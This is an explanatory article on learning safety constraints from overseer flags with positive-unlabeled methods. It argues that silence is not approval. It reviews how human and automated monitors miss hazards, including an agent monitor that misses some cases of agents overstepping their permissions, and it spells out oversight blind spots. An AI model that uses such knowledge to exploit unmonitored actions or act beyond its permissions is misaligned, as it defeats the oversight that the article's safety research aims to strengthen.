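# Learning safety constraints when unflagged actions are not confirmed safe

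## The problem: flagged actions, silent actions and what is unknown

Safety constraint learning is the part of machine learning in which an agent learns from data which actions it must not take. The data often come from an overseer, a person or automated monitor that watches the agent and may flag an action as unsafe. The unflagged actions include both safe actions and unsafe ones that the overseer missed. Learning from such data is called positive-unlabeled (PU) learning, which means training a two-class classifier from labeled examples of one class and unlabeled examples of both. The labeled class is called "positive," and here it is the unsafe actions.

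In a hypothetical example, a software agent that manages a company's servers performs 10,000 actions, of which 500 are unsafe. An overseer flags 200 of the unsafe actions and misses the other 300.

| Type of action | Actions | Unsafe | Flagged | Missed hazards | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File deletions | 1,000 | 300 | 180 | 120 | 820 |
| Permission changes | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 180 | 980 |
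| Everything else | 8,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 200 | 300 | 9,800 |

The agent never sees the "Unsafe" and "Missed hazards" columns. It sees 200 flags and 9,800 silences. A silence is the absence of a flag, whatever the cause, and a block or an emergency stop counts as a flag. The problem is how the agent should interpret the 9,800 silences.

### States, actions and safe sets

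A state is the situation the agent is in at a given moment, including which files exist, who has access to them, and what the task is. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as running a delete command. Whether an action is safe usually depends on the state. For example, deleting a file that has a backup is safer than deleting the only copy. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and a constraint limits which actions the agent may choose.

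The safe set consists of the states and actions that a learned constraint permits. Despite its name, it can contain unsafe actions if the constraint is wrong.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) studies a simple case of such learning. A language model plans moves in small grid puzzles and receives one bit of feedback per step, a warning if the move was dangerous. After a few attempts, it writes itself a list of rules and tries again. The formal aim is to maximize the visible reward while keeping the expected number of warnings at zero.

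Zero flags guarantees zero unsafe actions only if the overseer flags every unsafe action. The overseer in the table misses some, so flags can fall by a larger proportion than unsafe actions do. If the agent stopped all its unsafe deletions but kept making all its unsafe permission changes, flags would fall by 90%, from 200 to 20, while the agent would still take 200 of its original 500 unsafe actions.

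Gallego tested the opposite fault by putting false warnings on half of the harmless steps. Performance fell by 15% on average and by 59% in the worst environment. The experiments did not include missed warnings, which Gallego conjectures are worse because they leave "blind spots". The conjecture seems right to the extent that false warnings appear in some attempts and not others, because comparing attempts then exposes them but does not reveal a hazard that never draws a warning.

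### What the agent can count and what it cannot

The standard notation comes from the survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018). Each action has recorded features x, such as its type and the directory it touches. The true class is y, with y = 1 for an unsafe action and y = 0 for a safe one. The flag is s, with s = 1 if the overseer flagged the action and s = 0 if not. The agent observes x and s for every action but learns y only when s = 1.

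Three quantities describe how the flags arise:

- The unsafe rate α = Pr(y=1) is the share of all actions that are unsafe, here 500/10,000 = 0.05. The PU literature calls it the class prior and often writes it π, which is also the usual letter for a policy.
- The average flagging rate c = Pr(s=1 | y=1) is the share of unsafe actions that the overseer flags, here 200/500 = 0.4. The literature calls it the label frequency.
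- The flagging probability e(x) = Pr(s=1 | y=1, x) is the chance of a flag for an unsafe action with features x. It is 180/300 = 0.6 for deletions and 20/200 = 0.1 for permission changes. The literature calls it the propensity score.

The average flagging rate is the mean of e(x) over the unsafe actions, so each type is weighted by its number of unsafe actions: (300 × 0.6 + 200 × 0.1)/500 = 0.4. The unweighted average of 0.6 and 0.1 is 0.35, which is too low because there are more unsafe deletions than unsafe permission changes.

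When some types of unsafe action are flagged more often than others, the flagged actions misrepresent how common each type is. Deletions make up 60% of the unsafe actions but 90% of the flagged ones. In general, a type's share of the flagged actions is its share of the unsafe actions multiplied by e(x)/c, which for deletions is 0.6 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.9. The flagged actions would be a representative sample of the unsafe ones only if e(x) were the same for every unsafe action, an assumption known as "selected completely at random" (SCAR).

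If the overseer flags only unsafe actions, then every flagged action is also an unsafe one, and

Pr(s=1) = Pr(s=1, y=1) = Pr(y=1) × Pr(s=1 | y=1) = αc.

In the example this is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, which matches the 200 flags in 10,000 actions. The agent can calculate this product from the log but not the two factors, because many pairs give the same product. The 200 flags could come from an overseer who catches every hazard (c = 1) when 2% of actions are unsafe, or from one who catches a tenth of the hazards when 20% of actions are unsafe. In the second case, 1,800 hazards go unflagged. Separating α from c requires assumptions or evidence beyond the flag count.

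### Safe, unknown or approved

The simplest approach is to assume that a silent action is safe. Database researchers call this the closed-world assumption, under which anything not recorded as true is false. The assumption is sensible for an airline timetable, which is compiled to list every flight, but nobody guarantees that a log of flags lists every unsafe action. Bekker and Davis remark that the assumption "obviously does not hold" for PU data, and that people use it anyway because it lets them apply ordinary two-class methods unchanged.

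An agent that treats all 9,800 silent actions as safe is right about 9,500 of them, or 97%. But the 300 it gets wrong make up 60% of all the unsafe actions in the log.

In the PU reading, the safety of a silent action is unknown. Either the action was safe, or it was unsafe and the overseer did not flag it. Bekker and Davis give the example of a medical record with no diabetes diagnosis, which may belong to a healthy patient or to a diabetic who never saw a doctor. Silent actions are still useful data because they show what the agent ordinarily does and how often. Combined with an assumption about e(x), they also give the probability that a given silent action was unsafe.

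A more optimistic reading is that silence means approval, because the overseer was watching and could have objected. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), who introduce *MILE*, a method for teaching robots from human takeovers, write that a person who chooses not to intervene has shown that the robot's actions were "already good enough". This conclusion resembles the closed-world one, but it depends on the overseer paying attention and using silence to mean yes, rather than on the record being complete.

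Not everyone uses it that way. In 2014 Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, had people train a cartoon dog with rewards and punishments, and sorted 227 participants by when they gave feedback. Only 6 mostly punished mistakes and let correct actions pass in silence, the pattern under which silence means approval. Another 125 mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones, so from them silence meant "incorrect". (Of the rest, 93 usually responded to both and 3 seldom responded at all.)

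These counts don't transfer directly to safety oversight, where the overseer may have no reward button. They do show that silence means different things from different people, so its meaning has to be learned for each person. An algorithm that inferred each trainer's habits reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for one that assumed the same habits for everybody.

### Why an overseer stays silent

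An overseer may say nothing because they checked the action properly and it looked safe. Treating silence as approval assumes this is the reason, but silence has at least four other possible causes.

Sometimes an action goes unflagged because nobody checked it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on a widely used coding agent that by default asked its user before running commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with those permission checks switched off. When the checks were on, users approved 97% of the requests, so an approval is hardly more informative than the absence of a flag.

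Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and, once per session, replaced a permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The overall rate may understate how often careful users refuse, since Anthropic was making the case for an automated replacement for human approval, and testers in a practice environment have less to lose than developers working on their own code. These factors don't explain the decline within a session as easily.

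The tester study recorded decisions but not reasons, so it cannot separate people who did not read the command from people who read it and did not understand it. Lack of understanding is a separate cause of missed hazards. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports interviews in which novice supervisors relied on clear signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped moving. Such a supervisor would miss a hazard without a visible sign, however closely they watched. Permission changes in the running example are meant to be hazards of this kind, since nothing crashes when the agent gives the wrong account access to a folder.

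An overseer can also notice too late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a human expert who takes over once the robot's accumulated error passes a threshold. The threshold is low for a focused expert and high for a distracted one, who reacts only to critical errors or never. Silence just before a takeover is therefore poor evidence of safety. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) accounts for this in training by treating the robot's behavior just before an intervention as lower in quality. A late flag may leave the hazard unmarked and instead mark a harmless action that came after it.

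Finally, the overseer may see the problem and decide that it isn't worth interrupting. One supervisor in the operator study waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, a person makes a similar judgment, stepping in only if their own action would be better than what they expect from the robot by more than the effort of taking over. They give the example of a robot arm moving fast toward a jar at the edge of a counter. People are likely to step in if the jar is glass and less likely if it is plastic, even though the arm moves the same way. Korkmaz and Bıyık also say that non-intervention means "good enough", but in their model a person may let a bad action continue because stopping it takes too much effort.

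### Flags on safe actions, and papers that reverse the labels

PU learning normally assumes that a label is always right: Pr(y=1 | s=1) = 1. The running example keeps to this, and every flag in it marks a real hazard. Real overseers also flag safe actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an automated monitor blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. (With only 52 cases, a miss rate anywhere between about 9% and 30% would be compatible with the result.)

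Even a low false-alarm rate matters because safe actions are so common. At a rate of 0.4%, the overseer would wrongly flag 38 of the example's 9,500 safe actions and correctly flag 200 hazards, so about one flag in six would be mistaken. If f is the chance that the overseer flags a safe action, the formula for flags gains a term and becomes Pr(s=1) = αc + (1 − α)f, which is 0.0238 here. An agent that ignored the extra term would overestimate how many hazards the overseer had caught.

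In many robotics papers, "positive" means safe, because the labeled data are demonstrations that an expert completed safely. The unlabeled data mix safe and unsafe actions, and the safe ones resemble the demonstrations. The mathematics is the same with the classes exchanged, so the class prior for the running example would be 0.95 instead of 0.05. A "false positive" in those papers is a hazard that the classifier lets through, whereas it is a needless restriction when unsafe is the positive class.

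### One data set or two samples

PU formulas also depend on how the data were collected. The running example uses a single log of 10,000 agent actions. The overseer flags some of them, and the rest are the unlabeled data. Papers call this the single-training-set, one-sample or censoring setting. An engineer could instead take 200 unsafe actions from an archive of incidents and separately draw 9,800 actions at random from everything the agent does. This is the two-sample or case-control setting.

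Both procedures give 200 labeled and 9,800 unlabeled actions. The unlabeled actions differ, though. In the random draw, unsafe actions appear at their full rate α, so the engineer can expect about 490. The silent part of the log holds only 300, because the overseer has already taken 200 out. As Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk (2023), in *Single-sample Versus Case-control Sampling Scheme for Positive Unlabeled Data*, derive, the unsafe share of the unlabeled data in a single log is

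α(1 − c)/(1 − αc) = 0.03/0.98 ≈ 0.031,

against α = 0.05 in the two-sample setting. The gap widens when positives are common. In a worked count from *Learning from Indirect Observations* (2019), half of all cases are positive. Labeling 20 positives out of 100 cases leaves 30 positives and 50 negatives, while drawing 80 unlabeled cases separately gives 40 of each.

The average flagging rate, c, also changes meaning. In the log, c = 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 is the share of unsafe actions that the overseer flags. For the engineer's two piles, Bekker and Davis's conversion gives an unsafe share of 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.02 = 0.069 for both piles together, so c = 0.02/0.069 ≈ 0.29. This value depends on how many incidents the engineer chose to pull from the archive, not on how vigilant the overseer was.

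The same difference enters the training of a classifier. Training tries to minimize the expected loss, and since nobody has labeled any safe actions, PU methods rebuild that loss from the parts they can estimate:

expected loss = α × (average loss on unsafe actions, scored as unsafe) + (average loss on all actions, scored as safe) − α × (average loss on unsafe actions, scored as safe).

The middle term computes the loss for every action as if it were safe, and the last term subtracts that loss for the unsafe actions. The unlabeled sample can represent all actions when flagged and unlabeled actions are sampled separately, but with a single log the average must cover the whole log, including flagged actions. Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk point out that this requires changing one line of code.

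Using the two-sample version on single-log data can greatly reduce accuracy. They ran both versions on 18 data sets. On single-log data from handwritten digits, with a flagging rate of c = 0.9, the two-sample version classified 67.8% of test cases correctly, against 99.2% for the single-log version. With c = 0.1, the two-sample version was slightly ahead, 95.2% to 93.7%, because the two kinds of unlabeled data hardly differ at low flagging rates. They consider the mismatch risky when c is roughly 0.5 or higher. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found a similar loss when they tested two-sample methods on single-log data. They warn that most published comparisons understate what two-sample methods can do, because those comparisons use single-log data.

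The running example, with c = 0.4, falls just outside the dangerous range by that rule of thumb, but this is little reassurance because about half of the digits were positive, whereas hazards are 5% of the agent's actions. The closest match among the 18 data sets is a collection of hate speech with 11% positives. On single-log data, both versions scored about 89% there at every flagging rate, the same as a classifier that called every text harmless. When positives are this rare, accuracy doesn't reveal the mistake of applying the two-sample formula to a single log, but the estimated number of missed hazards does. An engineer who knew that α was 0.05 and made this mistake would expect 490 hazards among the silent actions, where there are 300.

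## What silence shows under each assumption about flagging

How much an agent can learn from a silence depends on how likely the overseer was to flag the action if it was unsafe. Let p be the probability that an action with features x is unsafe before anyone reviews it, so p = Pr(y=1 | x), and write e for the flagging probability e(x). If the overseer never flags a safe action, a review can end in three ways:

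- The action is unsafe and the overseer flags it, with probability pe.
- The action is unsafe and the overseer stays silent, with probability p(1 − e).
- The action is safe and the overseer stays silent, with probability 1 − p.

A silence rules out the flag and leaves the other two outcomes, so

Pr(y=1 | s=0, x) = p(1 − e) / [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)] = p(1 − e)/(1 − pe).

Elkan and Noto (2008) derived this in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, assuming every unsafe action is equally likely to be flagged. Bekker and Davis (2018) extended the derivation to flagging probabilities that vary with the features, in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*.

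In the running example, deletions have p = 0.3 and e = 0.6, so a silent deletion is unsafe with probability 0.3 × 0.4/0.82 = 14.6%, which matches the 120 missed hazards among 820 silent deletions. For a silent permission change, the probability is 0.2 × 0.9/0.98 = 18.4%. Before review, a deletion is more likely to be unsafe than a permission change (30% versus 20%). After silence, the permission change is more likely to be unsafe, because silence is decent evidence that a deletion is safe but tells us almost nothing about a permission change.

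The formula is simpler in odds, meaning the probability that an action is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe. A safe action always ends in silence and an unsafe one does so with probability 1 − e, so

odds of "unsafe" after silence = (1 − e) × odds of "unsafe" before.

If the overseer flags every unsafe action (e = 1), the odds that an unflagged action is unsafe drop to zero, so one silence proves the action safe. The agent learns nothing from silence if e = 0, because the odds don't change. When the overseer also flags safe actions, with probability f, the multiplier on the odds becomes (1 − e)/(1 − f). A false-alarm rate of 0.4% hardly changes it. But if a monitor flags safe and unsafe actions equally often, the multiplier is 1, and its silences are uninformative however many flags it raises.

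### Repeated silence

If n overseers independently review the same action and all stay silent, their silence multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by (1 − e)ⁿ. Lowering the probability that an action is unsafe from 5% to 0.1% means reducing the odds from 1/19 to 1/999, a factor of about 53. That takes 8 silent reviews at e = 0.4 and 38 at e = 0.1. A single silent review would be enough only if the overseer caught about 98% of unsafe actions.

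These counts hold only if reviewers miss hazards independently, so that one reviewer missing a hazard makes the next no more likely to miss it. If every reviewer misses the same hazards, the first silence lowers the probability from 5% to 3.1% at e = 0.4, and later silences don't lower it further. More generally, if there is a share h of hazards that no reviewer can detect, no number of reviews can bring the odds below h times their starting value. Getting from 5% to 0.1% is then impossible unless h is under 2%.

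The count can be wrong even when reviewers don't share a complete blind spot. Suppose eight overseers review all 10,000 actions in the running example, each flagging unsafe deletions with probability 0.6 and unsafe permission changes with probability 0.1, independently of the others. An engineer who knew only the average rate of 0.4 would expect 500 × 0.6⁸ ≈ 8 hazards to escape all eight. The correct expected number is about 86, nearly all of them permission changes, because the early reviews remove the hazards that are easy to see and leave those that are harder to see than average. It would take 29 reviews to reduce the share of hazards among the silent actions to 0.1%.

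The same caution applies when one overseer stays silent about many similar actions. A supervisor who doesn't know that a certain permission is dangerous won't flag it, however often it comes up. Capture–recapture methods, which compare the hazards each reviewer catches, can reveal some of this overlap.

### If every hazard has the same chance of a flag

To use the formula, the agent needs p and e, and it has neither. The most common way forward is the SCAR assumption, under which e(x) equals the average flagging rate c for every unsafe action. Then

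Pr(s=1 | x) = Pr(y=1 | x) × Pr(s=1 | y=1, x) = c × Pr(y=1 | x).

The agent can learn the left-hand side by training an ordinary classifier to predict flags. Elkan and Noto point out that dividing the classifier's output by c gives the probability that an action is unsafe. If the agent only has to rank actions by danger, it doesn't need c, because multiplying every probability by the same number doesn't change their order.

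They illustrated the correction with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points in a plane, labeling a random 20% of the positives. The corrected classifier's boundary was close to that of a classifier trained on all the true labels, at least where both kinds of point were common.

SCAR would hold for the server agent if the company sent a random 40% of its actions to reviewers who recognized every hazard. The assumption is harder to defend when a person watches the agent work and reacts to what they happen to notice. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) notes that most PU methods assume SCAR and calls the assumption "usually not realistic in practice".

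In the running example the assumption is false, and the correction gives the wrong answer even with the correct average, c = 0.4:

| Type of action | Flag rate | Flag rate divided by 0.4 | True unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File deletions | 18% | 45% | 30% |
| Permission changes | 2% | 5% | 20% |

If the company permitted any type of action with an unsafe rate below 10%, the agent would forbid deletions and permit permission changes. It would expect 50 of every 1,000 permission changes to be unsafe, when 200 are. The error is worse for unflagged changes, where the agent would calculate a 3.1% chance that a change is unsafe, when the true chance is 18.4%.

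The corrected rates imply 450 unsafe deletions and 50 unsafe permission changes. The total of 500 is correct but the split is wrong, so an engineer who audited a random sample to check only the overall unsafe rate would miss the error.

The agent could protect itself by assuming a lower c, but only one between 0.18 and 0.2. The estimated share of unsafe permission changes exceeds the 10% limit only if c is below 0.2, and c can't be below 0.18, because then more than 100% of deletions would be unsafe. With a value in this range, the agent would forbid the right actions, but it would also treat over 90% of deletions as unsafe. The log contains no evidence that c is in that range.

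### If the chance depends on recorded features

The weaker assumption is that flags are selected at random (SAR). The overseer may flag some kinds of hazard more than others, as long as the difference depends only on features in the log. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) contrasts this with "selected not at random" flagging, which depends on how likely an action is to be unsafe even among actions with the same features.

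Someone who knows e(x) can correct the estimates by dividing each flag rate by its own flagging probability. That gives 18%/0.6 = 30% for deletions and 2%/0.1 = 20% for permission changes, both correct. Bekker and colleagues describe this as weighting. Each flagged action counts as 1/e unsafe ones, so a flagged permission change counts as ten. However, large weights make the estimate sensitive to chance. If the overseer had flagged 16 unsafe permission changes instead of 20, the estimate would have been 160 instead of 200.

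The SAR assumption fails when flags depend on something that isn't in the log, such as how tired the overseer was. The formula for a single silence still holds if e is the average over those missing circumstances. But that average can change from week to week, and successive silences are no longer independent, because a tired overseer tends to miss several hazards in a row.

Usually nobody knows e(x), and then SAR alone isn't enough. Just as the total number of flags gives only the product αc, the flag rate for each type of action gives only the product e(x) × Pr(y=1 | x). All of these explanations predict exactly 180 flagged deletions and 20 flagged permission changes:

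| Explanation | Deletions: p and e | Permission changes: p and e | Unsafe actions | Chance that a silent permission change is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer misses nothing | 18%, 100% | 2%, 100% | 200 | 0% |
| Every hazard has the same chance of a flag | 45%, 40% | 5%, 40% | 500 | 3.1% |
| The true p and e, swapped | 60%, 30% | 10%, 20% | 700 | 8.2% |
| The truth | 30%, 60% | 20%, 10% | 500 | 18.4% |
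| Every permission change is unsafe | 30%, 60% | 100%, 2% | 1,300 | 100% |

Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine its true value. A longer log would make the 18% and 2% estimates more precise, but it would not make any row of the table less plausible than another. The log does set a lower limit on the true unsafe rate, which must be at least the flag rate because e cannot exceed 1. Deletions therefore exceed the 10% limit under every explanation, but the log doesn't show whether permission changes do.

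*When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (Weng and Engelhard, 2026) shows how this affects a fitted model in a medical setting. A diagnosis corresponds to a flag, since a patient who leaves a study before diagnosis looks the same in the records as one who never had the condition. In the main simulation, half of 4,000 patients had the condition, and half of those went undiagnosed. Two features determined who had the condition, and two others determined how soon they were diagnosed.

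They fitted p and e together and scored the result by the chance that p ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. Guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.57 when the model for e could use all four features, and 0.90 when it could use only the two that governed diagnosis, which was as good as a model trained on the true labels. A plain classifier that treated every undiagnosed patient as healthy scored 0.81, so modeling the flagging probability without restrictions was much worse than not modeling it at all. The two models tended to swap roles, with e predicting who was ill and p predicting who got diagnosed. In a variant where every ill patient had the same chance of diagnosis, the unrestricted model scored 0.24, well below guessing, while a simple SCAR method reached 0.90.

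### What can separate the two factors

Bekker and colleagues propose the restriction that fixed the simulation. They assume that e depends on only some of the features, and that the engineer knows which. This is most believable when the overseer can't see the other features, or sees them as raw sensor values and can't interpret them. If flagging depends only on the type of action, while danger also depends on the directory, then every hazardous action of a given type has the same chance of being flagged, and the problem splits into a separate SCAR problem for each type.

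Each of those still needs its own c. A common way to estimate it is to find a group of actions that are certainly unsafe, because the flag rate in that group equals the flagging probability. If all deletions in a certain directory are unsafe and the overseer flags 60% of them, then e for deletions is 0.6. This estimate can be too high, because actions that are certainly unsafe are often conspicuous and so more likely to be flagged. An overseer might flag half the permission changes that expose a password file to the public and almost none of the subtler unsafe changes. The engineer would then set e for all permission changes at 0.5 and might estimate that 40 are unsafe when 200 are.

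Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues, in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* (2022), ask which assumptions about the actions themselves would be enough to recover e(x) if it could take any form. Of four standard assumptions, only the strongest is enough: that the recorded features determine whether an action is safe, so p is always 0 or 1. All actions with the same features as a flagged action are then unsafe, and their flag rate is e(x). The running example doesn't meet this condition if action type is the only recorded feature, since 30% of deletions are unsafe. It might if the log also recorded whether a backup existed.

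Even then, the argument holds only if every kind of hazard has some chance of being flagged. The agent would have to conclude that any kind of action that is never flagged is safe, but a kind of hazard that the overseer never recognizes would also never be flagged.

Another approach restricts the shape of the two functions. *Joint estimation of posterior probability and propensity score function* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under mild conditions, the data determine both functions if they share a parametric form, such as a logistic curve. This rules out rescaling either curve, because a logistic curve multiplied by a constant is no longer logistic. But swapping the curves leaves their product unchanged, so other information is needed to tell which curve describes danger and which describes the overseer.

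Timing can also help. Weng and Engelhard found that a model of when diagnoses arrive scored 0.89 in their main simulation with no advance knowledge of which features mattered. The method needs follow-up to last until new diagnoses stop, when the remaining patients are presumably healthy. This reasoning is weaker for oversight. When late flags stop arriving, the engineer knows that the overseer has finished flagging, but hazards the overseer can't recognize will never be flagged.

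### If obvious hazards draw the most flags

A more specific assumption concerns which hazards an overseer misses. He, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Instance-Dependent PU Learning by Bayesian Optimal Relabeling*, suppose that a positive example is harder to label the more it resembles a negative one. They measure the resemblance by the probabilistic gap,

Δ(x) = Pr(y=1 | x) − Pr(y=0 | x) = 2p − 1,

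and assume that e(x) rises with Δ(x). Since the gap rises with p, this amounts to saying that the overseer is more likely to flag an unsafe action if its features make danger more likely. It is a special case of SAR.

Under this assumption, the flag rates still put actions in the right order, even though dividing by c no longer works. If p_A > p_B for two kinds of action, A and B, the assumption gives e_A > e_B. All four numbers are nonnegative, so e_A p_A > e_B p_B, and A has the higher flag rate. If p_A = p_B, then e_A = e_B and the flag rates are equal. So the action with the higher flag rate must have the higher probability of being unsafe. Bekker and Davis prove the same result in terms of an observed gap, Pr(s=1 | x) − Pr(s=0 | x), which equals e(x)(Δ(x) + 1) − 1.

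The running example satisfies the assumption. Deletions, permission changes and everything else are unsafe 30%, 20% and 0% of the time, and are flagged 18%, 2% and 0% of the time. An agent that knows which actions are more dangerous still has to choose a cutoff. A 10% limit on danger corresponds to some limit on the flag rate, but finding that limit requires knowing e for actions right at the cutoff. Under SCAR with c = 0.4, the agent would set the flag-rate limit at 4%, which is too high here because it would allow permission changes.

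The SCAR estimate is p × e/c whatever numbers are chosen, so it overstates the danger of hazards that the overseer catches more often than average and understates the danger of those it catches less often. When the overseer flags obvious hazards most often, the estimate understates the danger of the hazardous actions that look safest, which are also the ones an agent is most likely to be allowed to take.

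The preserved order applies to actions before review and can fail for those that remain silent. Among silent actions, 18.4% of permission changes are hazardous, compared with 14.6% of deletions, although permission changes are flagged much less often. If an engineer rechecked 100 silent actions and chose them by highest flag rate, all would be deletions, and about 15 would be hazardous. A hundred silent permission changes would include about 18 hazards. This reversal can't happen under SCAR, because the hazard rate among silent actions, p(1 − c)/(1 − pc), always rises with p.

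The assumption breaks when what looks safe to the overseer differs from what is safe according to the features. Suppose permission changes were far more dangerous than deletions but crashed nothing, so the overseer still flagged only a tenth of the unsafe ones. Even if every permission change were unsafe, the overseer would flag only 10% of them, compared with 18% of deletions. Novice robot supervisors rely on visible signs of trouble, which suggests this is a realistic worry.

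Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, introduce a labeling assumption that is more general than several common ones and removes the need to estimate e(x) for each example. They report that their method predicts better and runs faster than earlier methods.

### Testing whether flags are a random sample

An engineer who wants to check SCAR before relying on it can almost never refute it from flags alone. Any set of flag rates no higher than c fits SCAR perfectly if the unsafe rates are the flag rates divided by c, as the second row of the table of explanations illustrates. A flag rate above c would refute SCAR, because the unsafe rate would have to exceed 100%. Suppose the log recorded whether each file had a backup, and the unsafe deletions turned out to be exactly those of files without one. The flag rate for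 that group would be 60%, so an engineer who knew that c was 0.4 could reject SCAR. The 18% flag rate for all deletions is below c, so it would not be enough to reject SCAR.

Any more sensitive test has to assume something about which silent actions are unsafe. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, use the fact that under SCAR the flagged actions have the same mix of features as all the unsafe ones. Their procedure needs a value for the unsafe rate α, and it has four steps:

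1. Train a classifier to predict flags, and rank the silent actions by its output.
2. Add the top-ranked silent actions to the flagged ones until the set is as large as the expected number of unsafe actions. Treat this set as the unsafe actions.
3. Flag members of the set at random with probability c, and measure how far the flagged members' features differ from those of the whole set. Repeat this several hundred times.
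4. Make the same comparison with the real flags. If the difference is larger than in nearly all the random repeats, reject SCAR.

The test is useful because methods that allow e(x) to vary are slower and can be less accurate when it doesn't vary. On a sample of 5,000 photographs where SCAR held, a SCAR method classified 81% correctly and a more flexible one 72%.

Teisseyre and colleagues simulated flags on seven real data sets, with half of the positives labeled, to see what the test could detect. They recommend the version that uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures the distance between two distributions. This version kept false rejections within the intended 5% on all seven data sets.

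The test's ability to detect real violations varied widely. In one set of trials, the flagging probability depended on a single feature, rising from 27% to 73% as that feature went from −1 to 1. The test detected this in 24% of runs on one data set and in every run on another. In other trials, positives that were easier to recognize were flagged more often, as the probabilistic-gap assumption holds. When this effect was mild, the test detected it in 95% of runs on a set of breast cancer cases but only 6% on a set of image segments, barely above the false-alarm rate. A stronger effect raised detection on the image segments to 30%. Failing to reject SCAR is therefore weak evidence for it, and according to the paper, missing a violation is the more serious mistake.

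The method also depends on the second step finding the right actions, which requires features that separate safe from unsafe actions fairly well. The running example lacks such features if only the type of action is recorded. Suppose the engineer knows that α = 0.05. The procedure then adds 300 silent actions to the 200 flagged ones, and all 300 are deletions because deletions have the highest flag rate. The resulting set is 96% deletions, while the flagged actions are 90% deletions. Random flagging would rarely produce a gap of six percentage points, so the engineer correctly rejects SCAR.

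Now suppose SCAR is true and the overseer flags 40% of unsafe actions of each type, which gives 120 flagged deletions and 80 flagged permission changes. The procedure would again add 300 deletions, so deletions would make up 84% of the resulting set, compared with 60% of the flags. Because of this 24-point gap, the engineer would wrongly reject SCAR, even more firmly than before.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the overseer flags 60% of unsafe deletions, as before, but never flags a permission change. Every flagged action and every action the procedure adds is then a deletion. The two groups match, so the overseer passes the test, even though neither the overseer nor the procedure caught any of the 200 unsafe permission changes.

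In practice the engineer doesn't know α either. Teisseyre and colleagues found that overestimating it often pushed the false rejection rate above 5%, because safe actions then entered the set of supposed hazards. *Identifying Labeling Mechanism in Positive–Unlabeled Learning under Unknown Class Prior* (He, Liang and Liu, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need a value of α. It builds several candidate sets of positives, each with a different cap on the expected share of mistakes, then tests SCAR on each set, using a stricter threshold to account for the multiple tests. In the paper's experiments, the method reliably distinguished SCAR from flagging that depended on the features. But it still uses only flagged and unflagged examples, so it would probably also miss a kind of hazard that is never flagged and doesn't resemble the hazards that are.

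## How people and monitors decide when to flag

SCAR and SAR are claims about how overseers behave. Researchers can seldom refute them from a log of flags, but they can in an experiment, where they know which actions were wrong and can count how many the overseer let pass. Most of these experiments come from robotics and games in which people train a simulated animal, so the overseer judges whether an action is correct rather than whether it is safe. Several studies from 2026 come closer to measuring safety, by testing how often people and automated monitors catch harmful or faulty work by software agents.

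### Inferring what a trainer's silence means

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, give the full model behind the cartoon-dog experiments. The trainer judges whether an action was correct and gets this wrong with probability ε. A trainer who thinks the action was correct stays silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise gives a reward. A trainer who thinks it was incorrect stays silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise gives a punishment. So

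Pr(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

Pr(silence | incorrect) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋.

Suppose ε = 0.05. A trainer who punishes mistakes and says little about correct actions (μ₊ = 0.9, μ₋ = 0.1) is silent after 86% of correct actions and 14% of incorrect ones, so one silence divides the odds that the action was incorrect by about six. If the trainer instead rewards correct actions and says little about mistakes (μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9), one silence multiplies those odds by about six. If μ₊ = μ₋, silence does not change the odds.

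An overseer who can only flag never gives a reward, so μ₊ = 1. The chance of a flag on an unsafe action is then e = (1 − ε)(1 − μ₋), and the chance of a false alarm is f = ε(1 − μ₋). If the overseer does not flag an action, the odds that it is unsafe are multiplied by (1 − e)/(1 − f).

Loftin and colleagues build two algorithms on this model. Strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL) needs values for μ₊ and μ₋ in advance. In each situation, it starts by treating every action as equally likely to be the one the trainer wants. It takes the most likely action and observes the trainer's response. It then multiplies each action's probability by the chance of that response if the trainer wanted that action, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

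I-SABL ("inferring SABL") works out the trainer's habits as it goes. It begins with a random guess at the right actions and with every combination of μ₊ and μ₋ equally likely, then repeats two steps until the guess stops changing:

1. Using the current guess, calculate from the whole history how probable each combination of habits is.
2. Using those probabilities, choose the best-scoring action in each situation. A reward counts for an action, a punishment counts equally against it, and a silence counts for or against it depending on the inferred habits.

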